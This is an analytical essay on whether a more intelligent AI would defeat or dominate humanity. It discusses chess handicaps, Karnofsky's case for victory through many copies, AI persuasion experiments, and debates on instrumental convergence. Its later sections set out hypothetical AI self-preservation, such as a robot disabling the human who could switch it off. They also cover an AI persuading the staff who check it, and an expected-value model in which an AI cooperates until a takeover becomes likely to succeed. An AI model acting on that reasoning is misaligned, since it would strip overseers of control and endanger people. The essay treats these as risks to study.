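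AI developers can now study this with language models. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate with one another as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models got significantly better deals than others, so a person represented by a weaker model could lose money without learning why. The models also sometimes exceeded the buyer's budget or accepted deals they should have refused.

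The ordinary differences in price are modest, closer to paying a bit too much for a car than to losing control of one's life. The bad deals are more worrying because the right to walk away protects only someone who knows when to use it. A side that could mislead people about what they were giving up might get them to accept terms well below their $60. And people who depended on a machine for food or medical care couldn't easily walk away. A skilled bargainer might get something close to dominance if it could make people dependent in this way, but that would take many deals over a long time, and people could reconsider along the way.

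### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can be confident a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, even if they can't say how it would win. Someone who plays the chess program Stockfish can be sure of losing but can't predict which moves will beat them. If they could, they would be as good at chess as Stockfish. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think it is a mistake to ask for a detailed story of how a machine would defeat people and to feel safe when each story seems unlikely.

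Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, makes a similar argument. In titotal's account, he compares people fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concludes that you "cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal replies that an amateur can beat Stockfish if Stockfish plays without its queen. By Miles's reasoning about superior skill, Stockfish should win those games too.

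Yudkowsky and Soares are right that being unable to foresee an opponent's winning moves is no reason to feel safe. When titotal lost games while a rook up, it was usually because of a combination titotal hadn't seen coming. But predicting the winner requires knowing how the two sides start as well as how skilled they are. In the contest formula, the prediction is safe when R and S are equal and k is enormous. If S is much larger than R, we need at least a rough idea of all three. Chess players can make confident predictions about Stockfish because they have seen it play many games from the usual starting position, but nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity.

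However, the chess record gives little reason to trust in a large advantage. By the end of 2025, the Leela Chess Zero project reported that a person needed to be close to international master strength just to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen. Its developers hadn't expected to get so far in two years. Someone who read titotal's essay in 2023 might have concluded that a queen was enough to make an average player safe from any engine. Stockfish's losses with 30 points against 39 showed what one engine could do, and people could easily have mistaken them for a limit on all engines.

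It would be an equally large mistake to conclude from Leela's progress without a queen that it will one day beat masters when it starts with only a king and a few pawns. In a game with fixed rules, some handicaps are too large for any player to overcome, and we can't tell from the results so far how large a handicap has to be for that to happen. The prediction by Yudkowsky and Soares would be much stronger if they could show that people's lead in resources is small, or that a superintelligence would have time to reduce it before a conflict began.

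### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems might defeat humanity even if they were only about as capable as people. He argues that training such a system takes so much computing power that its developers could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If the copies shared a goal that conflicted with human interests, they could cooperate, earn money and acquire equipment, and they might defeat people much as a large, hostile population could.

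In the contest formula, this argument amounts to a larger R, with k still at 1. If 300 million copies compete with eight billion people, every copy and every person counts equally, and m is 1, the copies' share is less than 4 per cent. But copies don't sleep, so each could work about four times as many hours a week as a person with a full-time job. If each also thought ten times as fast, the 300 million would do the work of about 12 billion people, and their share would rise to 60 per cent. The speed is invented and the calculation is crude, but it shows how much Karnofsky's conclusion depends on speed and working hours as well as on the number of copies.

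Leela's games in Jerusalem give some idea of how little hardware a machine needs to take on many people at once. Running on a home computer with one graphics card, it played up to 12 games at the same time, each against a different person who could give that game their full attention. The effect of the time limits also supports Karnofsky's point about speed. Players who did well against Leela with 90 minutes on the clock would have done much worse with three minutes, and in a fast-moving conflict people might have only the equivalent of three minutes.

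The argument's weakness is that thinking is only one of the resources people use in a conflict. Three hundred million copies in a data centre have no bodies, and they depend on a building that people can enter and an electricity supply that people can cut. They would need equipment and human helpers before they were comparable to 300 million people. Karnofsky recognises this and suggests that they might earn or steal money, pay people to work for them and set up somewhere that governments couldn't easily reach. Each step would take time and could give them away.

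The copies would also have to agree with each other. The world's eight billion people don't act as a single side, and Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies cooperating much better than people do. Their shared training makes this more likely, but it could also give them all the same weaknesses, so a trick that worked on one would work on the rest. And if different companies ran rival systems, some of the copies might help people against the others.

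If Karnofsky is right, to stay in control people would have to limit how many copies of an AI system run at once, how fast the copies work and what equipment they can access, as well as how intelligent AI systems become.

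## Where better thinking stops producing better results

The returns to intelligence in a task are how much the result improves when the thinking behind it improves and everything else stays the same. In chess, a stronger engine can find a better move in nearly every position, so extra skill keeps improving the results, but in other activities it soon stops helping. For example, a brilliant cook can't soft-boil an egg faster than an ordinary one. If the returns are low in the activities that decide who has power, a superintelligence would have only a small advantage in skill, and people's larger resources would probably decide the contest.

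### A coin nobody can outguess

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Someone who knows this does best by always guessing heads, and will be right about 60 per cent of the time. Someone who guesses heads on only 60 per cent of tosses, to match the coin's bias, will be right about 52 per cent of the time. Better thinking can therefore raise accuracy from about 52 to 60 per cent, but no intellect that knows only the coin's bias can beat 60 per cent in the long run. The remaining error is called irreducible because no forecaster could remove it using the available data.

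How well someone can predict a coin toss depends on the data they have. If they could measure the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb, they might predict it much better. People can also sometimes control or prepare for what they can't predict. Someone who could swap in a two-headed coin wouldn't need to predict the toss, and people who can't forecast the weather a month ahead can still build roofs.

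Even a low limit allows large gains when the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly. Suppose a gambler knows about the bias and can bet at even odds against people who think the coin is fair. If she bets a fifth of her money on heads each time, her money will typically double about every 34 tosses, although she loses four bets in ten.

### What holds back a country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes the idea of returns to intelligence from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots achieves little once it has run out of planes. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks what would run short in the same way if intelligence were plentiful. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country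 of geniuses in a datacenter", and lists five things that would limit it:

- The speed of the physical world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
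- Complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- Human institutions. Laws, habits and governments slow down inventions that work. His examples include nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
- Physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer needs a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases.

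Chaos can severely limit forecasting. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about ten days, and measurements a million times as precise extend it by about twenty.

Slow physical processes limit the gains from faster thinking more than the gains from better thinking. If a project needs one year of thought and nine year-long experiments run one after another, it would still take nine years even if the thinking were instant. But a researcher who chose experiments well enough to need only three would finish in three years plus thinking time. Amodei mentions the possibility of needing fewer experiments, and expects very capable AI to eventually find ways around many of the limits, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. He therefore rejects both the idea that such AI would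 transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

He thinks the returns are high in biology. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He points out that the same few people often make them, and that many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Such delays probably look more avoidable in hindsight than they were, because we overlook the other leads that researchers could have followed and that went nowhere.

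*Machines of Loving Grace* is about the benefits of AI, so it assumes a system that wants to respect the law and avoid harming people. Amodei states this assumption when he discusses the limits institutions impose. A system that didn't care about clinical trial rules or property rights would face fewer of those limits.

Amodei is more worried in his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he imagines a country of 50 million such geniuses who take ten mental steps for every one that any other country takes. He writes that they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to try. He considers their lack of bodies the best counterargument, but replies that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, or build robots. They might not even need physical control, since people already do much on behalf of others they have never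 met.

This is compatible with his list of limits, because taking over requires an advantage over other people, not unlimited ability. Chaos and the speed of light limit both sides equally, but slow institutions may limit people more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions dealing with AI to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. In the 2024 essay, slow institutions hold back what AI can achieve, while here their slowness is a danger because AI may change faster than governments can respond. "A fairly good shot" is Amodei's judgement, and he doesn't calculate how large a lead in resources the geniuses could overcome.

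### How much room there is above people

Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many important tasks people already perform about as well as the irreducible error allows. They base two predictions on this, which the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes in full. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They expect this to hold particularly for teams of humans, and especially if the humans have simple automated tools.

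In the AI Futures Project's reply, Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the AI scenario *AI 2027*, accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. He points out that the fastest person can run at about 25 miles an hour, which is far below the physical limit, the speed of light. He also doubts that there is a single human level, because the best forecaster in a village is usually worse than the best in a city, who is usually worse than the best in the world.

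Alexander's best evidence comes from the history of forecasting. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to mark the limit of forecasting skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began his research around 1985, identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better. Around 2015, the forecasting site Metaculus developed ways of weighting many people's forecasts that beat individual forecasters. Each apparent limit turned out to be too low, so Alexander sees no reason to trust the current one. But he concedes that forecasting is an example favorable to his argument and that there may not be much room left to improve.

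*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replies that irreducible error isn't fixed, since better polls and tools make better forecasts possible. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the calculations behind a forecast are fairly simple, unlike those in chess, where enormous computation gives a machine a decisive advantage. Trained teams with modest tools can therefore extract nearly all the useful information from the data.

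Much of the progress Alexander describes did come from better methods and from combining people's judgements, which fits this reply. But his examples also give us reason not to assume that the methods of any one year can't be improved. Neither side can show how much room for improvement is left. We can find the limit on predicting a coin toss by tossing the coin thousands of times, but each election happens only once, so nobody can observe the best forecast that the data would have allowed. The record of the best forecasters shows only that forecasts can be at least that good.

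Forecasting social change seems to be especially hard. According to the guide, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* was very accurate about AI technology but mostly wrong about the direction of its effects on society, as he later conceded. This is only one forecaster's record, but it suggests that knowing what AI will be able to do doesn't help much in predicting its social effects.

### AI systems against debaters and fundraisers

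*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence about persuasion. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, without being told which it was, and then rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

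The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, raised agreement by about 13 points. All the human groups did worse.

| Persuaders | Number | How they prepared | Rise in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | No preparation | 4.7 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
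| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics and had a financial incentive to try hard, since they earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to AI and could win £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and looked up what the AI would have said at any point. They improved by too little to rule out chance, and AI systems in the same experiment still did 4.1 points better.

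When the researchers made the AI write messages of roughly human length at human speed, it lost its lead and did about as well as the coached debaters. Without those limits, it sent about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across the groups of humans and AI systems, those that made more claims persuaded more. Whether the claims were true mattered less, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

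In these experiments AI seems to have won by supplying more information, not by finding better arguments, which complicates the case for high returns to intelligence. The results are consistent with people being near the limit of how persuasive a single short message can be. But speed is a real advantage of AI systems, and nobody outside an experiment has to make them wait 92 seconds before replying, so a win that comes from speed still counts.

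In the fourth experiment, each participant had a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

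Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, most of them ten months after a conversation about politics. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

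The persuaders were strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a friend or family doctor might be more convincing. The participants had volunteered for paid online studies, and people who would never agree to such a conversation may be harder to persuade. The experiments didn't test spoken or face-to-face conversations.

### Whether the persuasion prediction has failed

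AI beat trained debaters and canvassers by a meaningful margin, at least at first. But each person worked alone, had to write every message during the conversation, and couldn't paste in prepared answers as an equipped team might. The AI's lead apparently came from the volume of information it provided, so a team with a well-organised file of facts might narrow that lead.

The other difficulty is that participants didn't act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy isn't an action, and it may be an improvement. Participants who donated did act, but many people want to help children and are glad afterwards that they gave. Losing 21 pence from a bonus they had just received also did them little harm.

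In a closer test, participants would be told that they could keep £5 and that giving it up would benefit nobody, and persuaders would then try to talk them into giving it up. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier research in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories or buy things, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. However, some purchases are good for the buyer, and testing the prediction also requires comparing AI with trained humans.

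*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. That claim is too strong for the persuasion prediction as they worded it. The results are stronger evidence against the reason they gave, that people are already near the limit at such tasks. In text conversations, at least, AI systems changed opinions considerably more than some of the best debaters in the world, and it would be surprising if none of this advantage carried over to requests that harm the person who agrees to them.

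### What a forecasting contest can prove

Testing the forecasting prediction requires a contest between AI systems and equipped human teams, with the same questions, deadline and data for both. The contest must include many questions, because luck can easily hide a small difference in skill.

Researchers often compare forecasters by their Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the data justify a probability of exactly 80 per cent on each of 50 unrelated questions. A perfect forecaster says 80 per cent every time and can expect an average score of 0.16, while a slightly worse one who always says 70 per cent can expect 0.17. After 50 questions, the worse forecaster will still have the better score nearly one time in five. It would take about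 250 questions for the expected difference between their scores to be twice the usual random variation.

A single win by an AI system in one of Metaculus's seasonal cups would be weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is mainly about teams, because competitors there mostly forecast as individuals. A large field also makes it more likely that the winner was lucky as well as good. Repeated wins would make luck a poor explanation, but they wouldn't show that AI could beat a team of superforecasters who shared information and used simple software. An AI system that could see the human crowd's forecast might also do well by copying it with small corrections, so a fair test would have to hide that forecast until the system had submitted its own.

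The size of the lead would also matter. In the example, even a perfect forecaster's average score is only 0.01 better than that of someone who is wrong by ten percentage points on every question. An AI system could beat every human team and still learn very little about who will win the next election. It might profit from a small lead over many bets, as the gambler did with the coin, but a government that has to decide once whether to go to war can't average out its luck.

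### Which abilities matter for power

An average over many activities can hide the ability that matters most. Suppose an AI system is far better than people at one activity out of ten and no better at the rest. People would have little to fear if that activity were chess, but a system that excelled at persuasion may be able to get people to help it with the other nine by lending it money, running its experiments or giving it access to equipment. Patel argues that power comes mostly from getting large numbers of people to cooperate, so high returns to intelligence in persuasion could matter more than low returns in many other areas. Persuasion could also weaken the institutional limits on Amodei's list, since the people who make up institutions can change their minds.

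The experiments don't show that an AI system could do this. Convincing someone to donate 21 pence is very different from convincing a bank to hand over control of its money. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI system has to reach people before it can persuade them, and that few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger about policy. The number of people a message reaches may matter more for influencing a whole population than how persuasive the message is.

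The power may go to people instead of machines. In the experiments, the AI systems argued for whatever the researchers told them to. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that companies, campaigns and governments with the best systems could gain influence over everyone else, and that the companies that build them could gain even more by deciding which positions the systems will argue for. Cheap persuasion might equally help a small charity compete with a rich one.

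An AI system with goals of its own might need to persuade only a few people, such as the staff who check its behaviour or decide what it can access. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that a system could persuade the staff who check it. Even if the effect fades over several months, that would offer little protection, because people can act before it fades. A donor who loses interest in Save the Children by the autumn has still given the money, and an employee who regrets giving a system access to the company's servers may be unable to revoke it.

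## Whether a more intelligent agent would seek to dominate

Premise (4), that the more intelligent agent will use its power over others, depends on what the agent wants as well as what it can do. For example, an AI system might be able to persuade a company to hand over its servers but have no desire to do so.

### Where the drive to dominate comes from

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It helps an agent reach a goal but doesn't supply the goal. Animals want to survive because natural selection favoured those that did. AI systems have no such history, so LeCun and Zador think these systems don't need a survival instinct and can serve whatever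 goals people set. They think people expect intelligence and dominance to go together because humans descend from social and often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals rise in rank.

Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun acknowledge that male elephants often fight for dominance and that male orangutans sometimes fight over females. They conclude that this behaviour has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Comparing the sexes supports this better than comparing species does. Male and female elephants presumably differ little in intelligence, so intelligence can't explain why only the males fight.

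LeCun later repeated the argument on Twitter. He predicted that humans would remain the "apex species" and compared future AI to a brilliant staff member with no wish to dominate.

Even if the drive to dominate comes only from evolution, engineers may not be able to keep it out of machines simply by not adding it. The language models behind today's AI systems learn by imitating what people have written, and people evolved to compete for status. A model might pick up some of that competitiveness from its training text without anyone intending it. An agent can also have a reason to gain power without any drive to dominate, just as someone can have a reason to see the dentist without enjoying it.

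### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell made this last objection when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread, in which Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of machine learning, mediated. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However unlikely the human is to intervene, the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

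Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to Russell's robot and there is a 1 per cent chance that the human will switch the robot off. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button that disables the human. Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button carries a 2 per cent risk of failure, the robot can expect only 0.98 and does better by leaving the human alone. Russell replied that this changes the example. It does, because pressing his button carries no risk, but Zador's version is closer to a world where people can fight back.

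Zador added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

LeCun thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, just as carmakers would be to leave out the brakes. A safeguard in the coffee example might subtract 0.05 for pressing the button. Pressing it would then be worth 0.95, less than leaving the human alone, so the robot would not press it. But if the human became 10 per cent likely to switch the robot off, leaving them alone would be worth only 0.90, and the robot would press the button. A penalty larger than 1 would always prevent this, but designers would also need to foresee every other harmful act. Richard Mallah, who also took part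 in the thread, thought there were too many such caveats to write into an objective.

LeCun therefore wanted designers to be able to correct objectives later, as societies do with laws. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had given a powerful system the wrong objective and was lucky it could still reset it. LeCun also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a specialised defensive machine would beat it if the two had similar computing power. If he is right, a hostile machine would be less likely to win, so it would have less reason to try.

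LeCun also considers instrumental goals, which an agent wants because they help with its other goals, much weaker than built-in ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate? One answer is that an animal that lives alone and finds its own food would gain little from controlling others. Instrumental goals can also be very strong. For example, many patients go through months of chemotherapy because they want to live.

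Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people can reliably give machines the right goals. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to human existence. LeCun also pointed out that AI systems in 2019 weren't autonomous, since engineers trained them in advance and they carried out a fixed task. This is no longer true of the agents AI companies run.

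Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, complains that nobody in the thread debated the right question, which a single example about coffee can't answer. He thinks they should have asked how likely it is, given what people believe about an agent's goals, that seeking power is its best plan or that it learns to seek power.

### Goals that help with almost any other goal

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Bostrom had already argued, in 2008 and 2012, that some instrumental goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. They concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these instrumental goals whatever else they want, which is called instrumental convergence. The usual examples are staying in existence, acquiring resources and information, and keeping one's final goals unchanged. A machine that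 wants to make as many paperclips as possible, Bostrom's standard example, will probably make fewer if someone changes what it wants.

Bostrom also holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, and infers that a machine's intelligence won't prevent it from having a goal for which power is useful. Zador and LeCun start from nearly the same idea, that intelligence doesn't supply goals, but infer that a machine needn't want power.

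Carlsmith made power the central example in 2021, arguing that it is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tried to find out how much of this one can prove. Tarsney describes an agent moving through a tree of decisions and chance events. From any position, the agent can bring about certain lotteries, meaning sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. A position gives more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

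Tarsney then considers an agent whose goals we know nothing about, so he treats them as random. It is no more likely to value one outcome than another, it could have any pattern of preferences, and it isn't indifferent to everything. It always chooses whatever has the highest expected value by its own standards. Its choice between two positions, A and B, depends on what "more power" means.

| A gives more power than B if | What the agent does |
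|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | More likely to choose A than B |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and slight changes to them in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| A would include all of B's lotteries, and others too, after some outcomes swapped places | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| A would include all of B's lotteries, and slight changes in every direction, after some outcomes swapped places | More likely to choose A than B |

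The first row is like a choice between a restaurant with four dishes and another that serves the same four plus fish. If we know nothing about a diner's tastes, there is a one in five chance that fish is her favourite and she goes to the second restaurant. Otherwise the two are equally good and she tosses a coin, so overall she chooses the second restaurant 60 per cent of the time. Money is roughly an example of the second row, because it improves an agent's chances whatever the agent wants. Survival usually gives an agent more power too, because a surviving agent can choose whether to act and a destroyed one can't.

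Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In a second position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the others at about 8 per cent each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance is about 92 per cent. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers the second position, where its chance is 25 per cent instead of 11. Neither position gives more power for every purpose, so we can't predict which one agents will choose just from knowing that they want power. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions can avoid this problem, and concludes that instrumental convergence may be of limited use in predicting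 what AI systems will do.

He makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent of this kind, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Instrumental convergence should therefore be a better guide to an AI system with a good chance of near-absolute power than to one in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close and pursuing power is risky.

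Power in Tarsney's sense is the ability to get results, and one agent's gain needn't be another's loss. He imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the order without having taken it from the others. When agents want different things and won't defer, each agent's power to get its way depends partly on the others being unable to stop it. An AI system that needed the same land and electricity as people would therefore have a reason to weaken them. Tarsney leaves open when this happens, and he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

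### Useful, but not at any cost

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks we should separate two claims that Bostrom's definition combines, that power would help many agents reach their goals and that many agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument about AI requires an even stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An agent can want some power without wanting that much, just as most people want to be paid for their work but very few want to rule the world.

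Defenders of the argument reply that AI systems may lack such scruples because training can give them the wrong goals. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about people losing power, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that loss. Thorstad accepts that simple systems have learned badly wrong goals, such as one trained to open chests with keys that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he thinks a system trained on text from nearly every field of knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake.

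Thorstad tested one of Russell's examples, in which a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and asked if it would give people tumours. It refused and gave moral reasons.

The refusal suggests that the model understood why the plan was wrong, which makes a disaster caused by misunderstanding less likely. But the refusal is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do. In an interview with Patel, Carlsmith said that developers can train a model to say what they want to hear, but the model may use different standards to choose between plans. Developers also can't test the most important case directly, by letting a system take over the world and then correcting it.

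Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It shows that, across the different ways of assigning rewards to the situations an agent could reach, the best plan tends to keep more options open. Shutdown leaves an agent with no options, so most of these agents would avoid it. Thorstad imagines adding a place called Dreamland, which contains an enormous number of harmless situations, such as counting sheep, and which nobody can leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to go there, and people could make AI systems safe by telling them about it. If a sophisticated agent would recognise this as a trick, then counting situations is a poor way to predict behaviour. Similarly, a decent person isn't likely to harm an old lady just because there are many ways to harm her and only a few to help her cross the street.

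This is a good objection to treating a trained system's goals as if someone had picked them at random, and it would also apply to Tarsney's random agents if we used them to predict what real systems will do. Tarsney, responding to an earlier version of Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that such criticism shows only that the claim about power-seeking lacks support, not that it is false. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

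Domination may also be a risk even if most agents would not seek power. If each of 100 separately trained systems had a 1 per cent chance of wanting to rule the world, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least one of them wanted to would be about 63 per cent. But that system might not be powerful enough to succeed, and people might use the others to stop it.

Carlsmith has since moved partly towards Thorstad's position. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he admits that his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. He argues that an agent with some reason to seek power will try to seize it only if, taking all its motives into account, it prefers its best plan for doing so to its best alternative.

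### Seizing control or cooperating

Suppose an AI system can either try to seize control or continue to cooperate. By its own standards, success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and cooperation is worth C. If its chance of success is p, an attempt has an expected value of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, or p. Trying to seize control is therefore the better choice by those standards only if p is greater than C.

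| Chance of success | Better choice if C = 0.6 | Better choice if C = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 70% | Seize control | Cooperate |
| 90% | Seize control | Cooperate |
| 97% | Seize control | Seize control |

Greater intelligence raises p, the chance that a takeover succeeds, since a more intelligent system can find better plans and hide them for longer. C, the value of cooperating as a fraction of the value of a successful takeover, depends on what the system wants and what people offer it, so equally intelligent systems can differ greatly in C. Suppose one system wants as many paperclips as possible and people let it use 1 per cent of the world's steel. Its C is about 0.01, so it should gamble on any chance of success above 1 per cent. If another system wants only a thousand paperclips and can easily make them, its C is almost 1.

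Intelligence can therefore make an attempt to seize control more likely without increasing any agent's desire for power. Imagine a large number of AI systems with values of C spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. An attempt is worthwhile for 20 per cent of them if each has a 60 per cent chance of success, and for 80 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance, even though their goals are the same in both cases.

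A system may also cooperate while it waits for a better opportunity. With C at 0.6 and a 50 per cent chance of success, it should cooperate today, but it might expect a 90 per cent chance next year. People would then learn little from its good behaviour this year. If it expected them to replace it before next year, cooperation would be worth less to it, and it might try to dominate sooner.

To include the scruples Thorstad describes, let d be how much the system dislikes what the attempt would require, such as lying to people or hurting them. The attempt is then worth p − d, so it is worthwhile only if p is greater than C + d. If C is 0.6 and d is 0.3, the system needs more than a 90 per cent chance of success. If d is 0.5, it would need a chance above 110 per cent, which is impossible, so no amount of intelligence would make the attempt worthwhile.

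Carlsmith's essay suggests that a large enough lead in ability could overcome this. A system that could take over in many different ways could probably find one that its scruples allowed, which would reduce d. With p close to 1 and d close to 0, an attempt is worthwhile whenever C is even slightly below 1, so a weak preference for being in control would be enough. This fits Tarsney's conclusion about absolute power. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have such an advantage if progress were very fast. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist and could help people guard against the new one.

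If a system wanted people to stay in charge, it would value cooperation more than success, so its C would be above 1 and it wouldn't try to dominate even if success were certain. Carlsmith recommends shaping both what AI systems want and what options they have, which includes making the peaceful option more attractive. People prevent crime in both ways, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. The calculation assumes that an AI system weighs its options consistently, but Thorstad points out that it may not.

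### Cooperation, avoidance and indifference

Greater intelligence might also raise C, because a more capable agent can find more ways to benefit from cooperation. Some people argue that even a powerful AI system with goals of its own would be more likely to cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them than to subjugate them. Animals with conflicting interests often treat each other in these ways. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily there. People usually avoid jellyfish instead of trying to wipe them out, and pay almost no attention to plankton. On this view, greater capability alone gives us no reason to expect subjugation, because it makes trading with others or avoiding them easier as well as subjugating them.

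A wider capability gap weakens some reasons not to dominate more than others. The risk of retaliation is one of the main reasons to avoid a fight, and it matters less as the other side becomes relatively weaker. Cooperation also requires the weaker side to have something to offer. People protect bees partly because they need them to pollinate crops, but a system with robots for every task might not need anything from people. It could still gain by leaving some work to them if their work was worth more to it than the land and energy they used.

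The many peaceful relationships in nature are also a poor guide to how likely a more intelligent agent is to live peacefully with less intelligent ones. People and plankton seldom compete for anything, but data centres already use land and electricity that people could use for something else. Where people wanted the same land as forest animals, they destroyed many of those animals through indifference alone.

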